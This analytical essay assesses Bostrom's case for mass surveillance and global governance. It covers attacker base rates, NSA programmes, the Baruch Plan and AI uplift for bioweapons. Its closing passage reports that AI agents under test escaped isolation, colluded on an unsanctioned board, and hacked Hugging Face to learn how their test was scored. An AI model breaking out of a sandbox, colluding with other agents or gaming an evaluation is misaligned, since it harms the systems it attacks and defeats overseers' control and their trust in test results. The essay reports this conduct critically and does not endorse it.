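Bostrom bases his estimate of more than 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual on the diversity of human character. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue from the same diversity, but claim only that at least a handful of people will want to exterminate humanity. An argument from diversity can show that there are some people in the residual, but not whether there are eight or 8,000. If there were eight, and 1 per cent of them were capable, the police in the example above would have to stop 87.5 per cent of attempts instead of 99.99 per cent.

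Direct evidence is scarce. Torres (2016) remarked in *Who would destroy the world?* on how little researchers had discussed who would use such means. Bleek counts only two known cases in which non-state attackers tried to make and spread anthrax or another aerosolised biological weapon: Aum's attempt and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media organisations in 2001.

Two cases suggest that such attempts are very rare, but we can't tell from them how many people would make one if it were easy. The number of attempts reflects N multiplied by w, so it can be low because few people are willing or because few are able. Some willing people may also never try because they assume they would fail, and they could change their minds if a weapon removed the difficulty.

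Counts of ordinary mass killings would probably mislead in the opposite direction. In 2015 a co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. He had completed professional training and had no political cause, so vetting and the study of extremist groups will not find everyone who is willing to kill strangers. But someone who kills 149 people would not necessarily kill billions.

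Willingness also depends on the weapon. Bostrom notes that malicious hackers have some of the motives he expects in nuclear attackers, but he thinks far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack maliciously, because a nuclear weapon does so much more harm. So w should usually fall as L rises, and anyone who estimates w from common crimes and L from a hypothetical doomsday weapon will overstate the danger.

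An attacker's aim can also make a weapon unsuitable. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes among attackers who want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries. Such a group would have no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable.

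Kallenborn and Ackerman also think that it would currently be much harder for an individual than for a group to cause harm on this scale. They find this reassuring because few ideologies could unite a group around destroying the world. The most likely are the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, and the belief, found in some forms of environmentalism, that humanity is a disease. An extreme concern to minimise suffering could in principle also justify killing everyone, but they know of no violent group that has adopted it. The need to recruit a group would offer less protection if technology let one person do the work of a team, because a lone attacker does not have to convince anybody.

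### Which weapons fit the profile today?

Nuclear weapons are not a Type-1 vulnerability today. They have a very high L but, outside governments, a very small N. Their fissile material is scarce, so governments can guard it. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that terrorists could steal or build enough bombs to threaten humanity directly. They worry more about terrorists who try to start a war between nuclear states by breaking into command systems, faking signs of an incoming missile, or staging an attack that seems to come from a rival. Such a war could cause enormous loss, but the terrorists' success would depend on the reactions of frightened leaders. Better-protected warning systems would address this danger more directly than cameras in every home.

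Nerve agents are much easier to make, as Aum showed, but each attack kills far too few people to reach Bostrom's threshold. Aum's subway attack killed 13 people, and it would take more than 90 million attacks like it to reach the threshold. Even if every attack killed 1,000 people, it would take 1.2 million. A country has good reason to investigate suspicious purchases of chemicals, but hardly a reason to monitor everyone to save civilization.

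Cyberattacks have almost the opposite profile to nuclear weapons. The equipment is everywhere, preparation can be nearly invisible, and many people are willing to attack. Criminals have shut down city services for ransom. But most attacks destroy data or interrupt services, and engineers can usually restore them. In 2019, Bostrom called contemporary cyberattacks dramatically less destructive than nuclear ones. Since then, AI has made skilled hacking available to more people, which raises N without necessarily raising L. A cyberattack would come closer to a Type-1 weapon if it could disable vital systems and kill millions of people before engineers could repair the damage.

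An armed drone is cheap, but it can usually kill only a few people. Killing millions would require a vast number of drones, explosives for each, and somewhere to store them, which takes money and leaves traces. Bostrom mentions swarms of killer drones as a weapon that might tempt states to strike first, which would be a Type-2a vulnerability. They could become a Type-1 vulnerability if individuals could make whole swarms cheaply and in private, but nobody can do that now.

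Engineered pathogens come closest to making the monitoring of people seem unavoidable. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biotechnology the only existing basis for a weapon that terrorists could plausibly make and use themselves to threaten humanity directly, because organisms reproduce and contagious ones spread without further help. The work of making a pathogen also looks much like medicine. Synthetic biology has been reducing the skill required, and AI models could reduce it further. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that in 2017 a fairly small company synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans. Student teams now enter genetic engineering competitions with projects that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have managed several years earlier.

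That is still some way from a weapon that could devastate the world. A solitary attacker would also lack a company's staff and suppliers, and the expert supervisors a student team may have. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about how soon terrorists could overcome the remaining obstacles, and they judge terrorism extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. However, they define existential harm as extinction or a global collapse of civilization, whereas a pathogen that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Their conclusion therefore does not exclude a Type-1 vulnerability, though the same obstacles make one less likely. Engineered pathogens probably don't create such a vulnerability today, mainly because making one that works still takes more skill than most willing attackers have.

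### When only interception remains

Interception becomes the only option when nothing else can reduce the risk enough. For that to happen, one use of the weapon, or a few dozen uses by people who never meet, must cause an intolerable loss. Too many people must be able to make it for vetting to work, and its ingredients must be too common to control. Some attackers must be impossible to deter, and no defence can make their attempts fail or limit the damage in time. N, w, s and L then stay at dangerous levels, and governments can change only d.

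Even then, a society has no protection, with or without cameras, if the preparations are too quick, too well hidden or too ordinary-looking for the police to catch.

The case for watching everyone therefore depends on a fairly narrow group of technologies that are dangerous enough for every other protection to fail, but slow and noticeable enough that surveillance could still work. No existing weapon clearly belongs to this group.

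## Whether mass surveillance could stop rare attackers

Even if every other protection failed, mass surveillance would be of little use unless it stopped nearly all attackers. This is hard because attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag innocent people.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, or one person in a million, which is roughly Bostrom's figure for the apocalyptic residual. If a surveillance system flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will raise 297 true alarms and about 300,000 false ones. A person it flags would then have only about one chance in 1,000 of being a plotter.

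Overall accuracy obscures this. The system classifies 99.9 per cent of the population correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify 99.9999 per cent correctly.

If the police jailed everyone this system flagged, they would jail about 1,010 innocent people per plotter. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept a hundred. To meet that limit, the system could wrongly flag no more than 29,700 people, an error rate of about 0.01 per cent, which is a tenth of the rate in the example. The country would still be holding nearly 30,000 innocent people, and three plotters would be free.

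The example also assumes that each person is screened only once. If the tags reassessed their wearers every day with the same error rate, they would produce about 300,000 false alarms a day.

### How further checks help

A false alarm could end with a brief check instead of prison. An officer might need ten minutes to find out that a man with a gas canister is going to a barbecue. At that rate, checking 300,000 alarms would take 50,000 hours. A country of 300 million could provide the 6,250 officers needed to do that in one day, working eight-hour shifts.

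Suppose these officers, and then a team of detectives, each recognise 99 per cent of the plotters who reach them and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the innocent.

| Stage | Plotters under suspicion | Innocent people under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| After the software | 297 | 300,000 |
| After the officers | 294 | 3,000 |
| After the detectives | 291 | 30 |

Each check changes the odds of guilt by a simple rule:

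odds afterwards = odds before × (share of plotters flagged ÷ share of innocent people flagged)

The software multiplies the odds by 990, and each later check multiplies them by 99. The odds that a given person is a plotter start at one to a million and end at almost ten to one. Richer data helps in the same way. A strange purchase might mean little on its own, but it means more if the buyer has also rented a remote shed and started to avoid his friends.

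The multiplication works only if the checks make different mistakes. If the software flags a microbiologist because she is growing bacteria, the officer may suspect her for the same reason. If the officers could clear only half of the innocent people, 150,000 would remain. Each check also misses a few plotters. In the table, nine of the 300 escape, so the system catches 97 per cent, far short of the 99.99 per cent that a sufficiently deadly weapon could require. The officers could miss fewer by clearing people only when they were completely sure, but they would then pass on many more innocent people.

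Bostrom's panels of a hundred citizens would need 30 million viewings to review 300,000 alarms. At least ten members of a panel must vote for an investigation. The share of innocent people referred would depend heavily on how odd innocent behaviour looks to strangers. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to investigate, the panels would refer about 3 per cent of innocent people. With a 10 per cent chance, they would refer about 55 per cent.

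Developers would also have to teach the software to recognise a plotter. Banks can train fraud detectors on huge numbers of confirmed frauds, but for aerosolised biological weapons developers would have only Bleek's two cases. A program trained on those would learn to look for a rich cult with spray trucks and for someone posting letters, and the next attacker may resemble neither. Developers could instead program the system to look for the physical steps a weapon requires, but they could not do this for a weapon nobody had foreseen.

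### Two American programmes

The US National Security Agency (NSA) once collected the telephone records of much of the American population. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Under secret court orders, certain telephone companies handed over nearly all of these records, and the agency kept them for five years. Analysts had to start each search with a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. They could then trace that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further.

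The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal watchdog with access to classified files, examined twelve cases that the intelligence agencies had presented as successes. In five, the records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In seven, they added or confirmed details about suspects or plots the government already knew of, and in four they gave investigators quick leads in an urgent case. Some cases belonged to more than one group. The records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect in only one case, and he had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. The Board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped discover or disrupt a plot. An expert panel appointed by President Obama agreed, writing in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute that the information "was not essential to preventing attacks"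 and that investigators could readily have obtained it with conventional orders.

Officials often cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was already monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to ask him about the right mixture for explosives. The decisive clue came from watching one dangerous person closely. The telephone records contributed one number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about. The plot collapsed partly by accident, because agents questioned an imam about Zazi and the imam warned him. The FBI's Denver office put more than 100 agents on the investigation, and no police force could do that for each of 300,000 false alarms.

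The emails came from surveillance under another law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners it believes to be abroad. The Board reviewed this programme separately in July 2014 and was much more favourable. It found about 30 cases in which Section 702 surveillance had provided the first clue to unknown terrorists or plots. In 2023 the Board again judged the programme valuable, but a three-to-two majority saw much less evidence that searching the collected messages for information about Americans was useful, and wanted a court to approve those searches.

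The two programmes differed in the kind of data they collected as well as in breadth, and the text of an email reveals far more than a list of calls. But the more successful programme began with chosen targets, about 246,000 of them in 2022, or roughly 0.003 per cent of the world's population. Its record is evidence that reading suspects' messages can uncover plots, but does not support reading everyone's messages.

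Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because a court approved a one-year certification in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing court orders run until 17 March 2027. In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to renew the law. Many opponents want agencies to obtain a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about Americans. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the officials wanted a vote before January, when a new Democratic majority would probably insist on stronger warrant rules.

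### Cameras and ordinary crime

Street cameras look more like Bostrom's scenario than telephone records do, and criminologists have studied them for decades. In 2019 Eric Piza and three colleagues combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens reduced crime more than those that only recorded.

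Cameras may be more useful for investigating crimes than for preventing them. Matthew Ashby's 2017 study of about 250,000 crimes on British railways found that police had footage in 45 per cent of cases, and that it was useful in about two-thirds of those. But they mostly used it after the crime, which would be too late to stop someone from releasing a pandemic virus.

The 13 per cent is not an estimate of how many mass murderers cameras would catch, because public cameras prevent crime largely by making thieves afraid of arrest, and the attackers who worry Bostrom would not be afraid. Street cameras also do not cover the kitchens and sheds where someone might build a weapon. The studies do undermine the assumption that cameras would make crime nearly disappear.

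### Attackers who adapt

A patient plotter might study a surveillance system for months before acting, which few car thieves would do. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how a terrorist group could defeat airport screening that selects passengers by a fixed profile. The group sends its members on several harmless flights, then uses those who repeatedly get through without extra searches to carry out the attack. It doesn't need to know the profile, as long as the system treats the same person the same way each time. Random searches lack this weakness because a passenger who wasn't searched on one flight may be searched on the next.

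People who wore Bostrom's tags could run similar tests. A plotter could buy a lawful but suspicious chemical to see whether an officer called, or several plotters could divide the work so that each did only things that looked harmless. But both tactics are risky. A system that stored records of earlier behaviour might detect the series of tests, and each extra accomplice could turn informant. An attacker who detects surveillance may also give up, as Zazi did when he found out that the FBI was watching him.

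Even so, a detection rate measured on people who weren't trying to hide would overstate how often surveillance catches the attackers who matter most, because they have thought hardest about how to evade it.

### The anthrax letters and the problem of insiders

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating the scientist Steven Hatfill but never charged him, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland who had helped it analyse evidence. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

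The FBI relied partly on a flask of spores in Ivins's care. The spores had genetic mutations that seemed to match those in the letters. It also relied partly on his unusual late nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science in 2011. It found the genetic results consistent with an origin in the flask, but said the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The FBI replied that it had based its conclusion on the whole investigation.

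If the FBI was right, the attacker was a man the government had trusted with anthrax for years. Much of the footage from a camera would have shown him doing his job. An expert who watched it might have asked what he was doing at night, but an ordinary freedom officer would probably have seen a scientist working late. If the FBI was wrong, the real attacker escaped one of the largest investigations in its history. Constant recording would then have helped greatly, because the police could have searched the footage for whoever filled the envelopes. That might have stopped further letters, but if the pathogen had been contagious, finding the attacker after the first release would not have stopped it from spreading.

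A surveillance system could itself employ potential attackers. If it had a million staff and one in a million people belonged to the apocalyptic residual, it would employ one such person on average. The number could be higher, because anyone planning mass murder would have a reason to seek a job that let him ignore alarms. Bostrom's checks on the officers would make this harder for someone acting alone. But secret agencies already take precautions against their own staff, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, still revealed the telephone programme to the press in 2013. Snowden's aim was to expose surveillance, but a murderer with similar access might be just as hard to spot.

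### What a physical panopticon would add

A defender of Bostrom can fairly object that none of these programmes monitored people as closely as the High-tech Panopticon would. Telephone records could show that Zazi had called an accomplice, but a tag would have filmed him typing his emails and preparing the explosives. The Panopticon would look for people making weapons, which every attacker has to do, whereas the American programmes looked for associations with terrorists.

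This could greatly reduce false alarms. In "easy nukes", hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to assemble the parts of the bomb. If only one innocent person in a billion did so, a country of 300 million would usually have no false alarms, and the error rate of 0.1 per cent in the earlier example would be far too high. Work on an engineered pathogen is much harder to tell from ordinary research, so for that the rate might be about right, or even too low among biologists.

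The objection therefore shows that the failure of bulk collection of telephone records does not prove that total surveillance would fail. But if the old programmes were too different from total surveillance to be evidence against it, they are not evidence that it would work.

Prisons are a closer comparison. Guards control where prisoners go, search their cells and read much of their mail, yet prisoners still obtain drugs and phones, and well over a hundred people a year have died by homicide in American state prisons. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom in some ways, because prisons hold many violent people, often have too few guards, and do not film every hand movement. It favors him in others, because a prison is small and the staff know who the inmates are.

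### Could anyone show that interception was nearly perfect?

A government could measure the Panopticon's false alarms within weeks, because it would have millions of innocent people to observe. It would find the share of missed plotters much harder to measure. If a system faces n real plotters and catches them all, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses less than about

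3 / n

of them. To show that it missed no more than 1 per cent, the system would have to stop about 300 real plots without a failure. To show that it stopped 99.99 per cent, it would have to stop about 30,000. If it had faced only two and caught both, its true miss rate could still be as high as 78 per cent. Even these figures assume that future plotters would resemble past ones.

A government could test its surveillance system with mock attacks, which can quickly reveal a bad one. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers had smuggled fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. But passing such tests would show only that the system could stop the methods the testers had thought of. A decade without attacks would not prove that the system worked either, because officials could not tell whether it had deterred attackers or there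 had been no one to deter.

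## Why the argument also calls for global governance

Even if every government could stop every would-be mass murderer on its territory, governments would remain dangerous. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, the people preparing the attack are officers carrying out orders, and the police who watch everyone work for the same state. Bostrom therefore argues that general protection requires both preventive policing and global governance strong enough to bind states that have good reasons to cheat on agreements or refuse to sign them.

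Bostrom allows that better surveillance might help a little by making disarmament treaties easier to verify, for example if a government could show foreign inspectors what its weapons engineers had been doing. But he finds it equally plausible that better surveillance would make conflict between states more dangerous, as strong domestic control may have done in the past.

With effective global governance, he writes, the solution becomes trivial. The governing institution would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors with whatever powers they needed to make sure nobody built new ones. It might also keep some weapons of its own in case a state tried. The solution is trivial only because he assumes an institution that nuclear-armed states would obey, and creating one is the hard part.

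### The state that refuses to watch its citizens

Global governance also matters for some Type-1 technologies, because a pathogen can spread across borders. If one malicious release could kill billions, Bostrom argues, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the means to prevent it. He compares such a state to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven, even if it is otherwise well run and has refused surveillance because its constitution guarantees privacy. Other countries would have grounds to complain, since the refusal would endanger them too.

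An invented example shows how much one country's refusal could matter. Suppose that 199 of 200 countries have each cut the chance of a catastrophic release from their territory to one in 100,000 a year, but in the last country it is still one in 100. The world faces a risk of about 1.2 per cent a year, or 70 per cent over a century, and the one country accounts for more than four-fifths of the annual risk. If it matched the others, the risk over a century would fall to about 18 per cent. The difference could be even larger if plotters moved to the country without surveillance. Bostrom notes that they can already seek out places with lax rules on access to dangerous pathogens.

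The argument for global governance is weaker if devastation would take hundreds of separate attacks. A small country that ignored people building city-destroying bombs would endanger its neighbours, but it might not contain enough attackers to threaten civilization.

The comparison with a failed state is also imperfect, because a failed state can't control its territory, whereas a government that refuses to film its citizens may control its laboratories very well. Bostrom allows for this, since he would accept surveillance or "whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use almost perfectly. A country could then keep its privacy laws if it protected its neighbours in some other way, but somebody would have to judge whether it had done so. A wrong judgment would either take away a free country's liberties for nothing or leave the world exposed to malicious use.

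Forcing a country to comply could also be dangerous. Threatening a nuclear-armed state with war over its privacy laws would risk nuclear war in order to prevent another catastrophe.

### A dominant superpower

The body that compels states could be a single country rather than a world parliament. Bostrom remarks that, as far as the VWH is concerned, it would in theory be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose protective measures on everyone else in a dire emergency. He isn't recommending this, but it follows from how little he asks of global governance, which must prevent devastation but need not use fully legitimate means or make states cooperate on anything else. He adds that a superpower might act faster than a conference, but that a country with so much power would already amount to a weak form of global governance.

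Rivals that saw a country approaching such dominance would have a reason to attack before it got there. Global governance was supposed to remove that kind of incentive.

A superpower can also be wrong about who is dangerous. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, claiming it had weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors had been searching the country for months without finding stockpiles, and American investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had any in 2003. The inspectors provided a useful independent check on the claim but could not stop the invasion.

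### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, oversaw the original plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly in most of the major areas of atomic energy.

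The authority would own all fissile material because the planners doubted that inspection and policing would work, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. If only the authority could lawfully run uranium plants, any other plant would be an obvious violation, and inspectors would not have to find out what each country's plants were really for. The planners also wanted the authority to do research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they thought a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats.

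President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher by adding punishment for states that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Baruch introduced the plan on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) calls an all too accurate prophecy.

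Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out the controls. Each proposal required one side to trust the other. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to destroy theirs under Gromyko's before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

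The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes negotiations that continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, is much weaker than the proposed authority and relies on the inspections that the planners of 1946 had distrusted.

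Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied efforts to bring nuclear weapons under international control from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". They think such proposals were politically possible because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was a sense of crisis in international affairs. Everyone had also seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas governments might have to agree on how to control a future technology before seeing any such demonstration.

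This failure supports Bostrom's worry about timing. He warns that negotiations can drag on for decades, and that by the time one reluctant state agrees, another may have changed its mind. But the failure also counts against his remedy, which is in one respect harder to carry out than the 1946 plan. Bombs required scarce materials that an authority could own. An authority for engineered pathogens would have to supervise ordinary biological laboratories, or check how well every government was policing its own people.

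### Who would control the authority?

Bostrom himself warns that a world authority, even if states agreed to it, would be a single point of failure, because a pernicious ideology or special interest group might capture it permanently. He adds that people might consider it less legitimate than their own governments, and that it could be more prone to bureaucratic paralysis. Ordinary mistakes would also be harder to notice. A country with a bad laboratory rule can see that its neighbours are doing better, but it couldn't make that comparison if every country had the same rule.

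A related dispute is over whom security policy should protect. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed that it should aim to protect humankind, because policies designed to protect individual nations could make threats to human survival worse. He expected both nation states and global institutions to provide this protection through mutual restraint, resilience and stronger capabilities, and did not propose a world police force.

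In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry about what leaders could do in the name of that idea. Sears drew on a theory from the Copenhagen School of security studies, which holds that leaders who present something as a threat to survival can justify measures that normal politics would not permit. Governments have long defended exceptional powers this way. Hobson and Corry fear that the same reasoning on a planetary scale would empower "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy, and that dominant states would pass off their own interests as those of humanity. They point to past violence in the name of humanity and civilization, and call the VWH the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security could lead.

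Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and it can pass. A risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm one day. Bostrom's undiscovered black ball is a risk in this sense, so an authority with emergency powers to guard against it could never say that the emergency was over.

They warn about how people might use the idea but do not offer another way to stop a pathogen. Their warning applies most strongly to an authority with an army and a mandate to prevent any catastrophe. A body that could only inspect certain laboratories and publish its findings would be much harder to turn into a world government, though it would have less power over a state that refused to cooperate.

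### Many centres of authority

Decentralists would rather not put any single body in charge. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied polycentric governance, in which many formally independent bodies make decisions and adjust to one another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined how communities share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, which stopped anyone from buying extra cows to fatten on the shared land. The communities that lasted tended to monitor their members' behaviour, punish first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily, and nest small organisations within larger ones. Ostrom later argued that action on climate change should not wait for a single global agreement.

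Buterin reaches a similar position in his essay "Balance of Power" (December 2025) because he fears governments, companies and mobs that become too strong. He wants technology and control over it to spread widely enough that none of them can dominate. He relies on d/acc to make a world with many powerful actors safer.

For dangerous technologies, a polycentric system might consist of overlapping treaties, states that inspect one another, and several independent bodies able to raise the alarm. The overlap is essential. If three inspectorates check the same laboratory, each misses one violation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one violation in 1,000 will escape all three. But if each inspectorate checks only its own country, the weakest one can put every country at risk.

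Bostrom's definition of global governance would allow such a system, because it requires reliability but not a world government. He and the decentralists therefore disagree mainly about whether such a network could be reliable enough, which depends on the type of vulnerability.

International cooperation has the best chance with Type-2b problems, in which the harm builds up slowly and a few cheats do little damage. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which successfully curbed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Countries have done much worse on greenhouse gases, which are far more expensive to give up.

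Type-2a problems are harder, but mutual inspection can help if the weapons are easy to count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases. The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Such a slow breakdown is tolerable only if cheating brings no sudden advantage, whereas in a true "safe first strike" world one hidden violation could decide a war.

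Type-1 technologies are the hardest for a polycentric system to control, especially a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. The light punishments for first offences that Ostrom observed could work only against breaches that come before a release, such as running an unlicensed laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing it. Overlapping inspections might have exposed that programme because it needed large factories, but they would be much less likely to expose five people in a shed, whom only the local police could realistically find.

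Neither a network nor a world government offers much protection against a Type-0 accident, because by definition even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with the technology. Independent reviewers might notice a mistake that a single authority missed, but they would have to persuade every laboratory to stop.

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI is at a much earlier stage than any of these treaties. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. The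 incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the Baruch Plan. It might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not in itself let either side inspect the other's laboratories.

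## How AI raises the danger and lowers the cost of surveillance

AI could change the two practical conditions that have kept the case for watching everyone largely hypothetical. Few of the people who might want to kill millions know how to do it, and no government could employ enough people to watch everyone else.

### AI and laboratory skill

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer difficult questions about biology. But Aum's scientists lacked practical experience as well as knowledge, and a chatbot can't do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners do real laboratory work.

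In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their tasks modelled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

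Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made beginners anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed.

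The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few participants succeeded that the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the other hand, the participants started with a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

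The harm formula can show roughly how many more attacks the police would have to stop if AI made more people capable of them. In the earlier example with 10,000 capable people, there was one successful attack a century without the police stopping anyone. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 1.4, the police would have to stop about 30 per cent of attempts to keep to one successful attack a century. If it multiplied the number by 2.62, they would have to stop about 62 per cent. AI would have to multiply the number by 8,000 to produce the example in which the police had to stop 99.99 per cent, and nothing in the trial suggests an effect of that size.

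### What developers report about newer models

Models have improved since then, and most of the evidence about the newer ones comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on their tests of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) covers a model released in June in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model will help people build chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

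Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it admits that this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions, on which human experts averaged 0.22. Non-expert teams in a planning exercise rated the model's help as moderate to high for most steps. But close examination found critical gaps in every team's plan, and the company could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

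Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reached the same two conclusions in September, "with some uncertainty". Notebookcheck, a technology website, reports that OpenAI's strongest released model, GPT-6 Astra, has a biological and chemical rating of High, one level below Critical.

The developer Reflection was more reassuring about its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and concludes that neither Beam nor a rival model, Kimi K3, gave them material help. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with a significant outlier. Comparing two models also can't by itself show that neither helps.

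The difference between planning and doing may explain much of this. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the trial by Hong and colleagues with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. AI therefore seems to have helped beginners more with knowledge than with practical skill. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we don't know whether this is still true.

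The two thresholds also matter differently for surveillance. CB-1 concerns people with ordinary training, who could be anywhere, so it bears directly on Bostrom's argument. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams. Because such a team needs money, equipment and staff, detectives have a better chance of finding it without watching everyone, unless it works for a government, in which case that government's police won't stop it anyway.

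### When the attacker is a program

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

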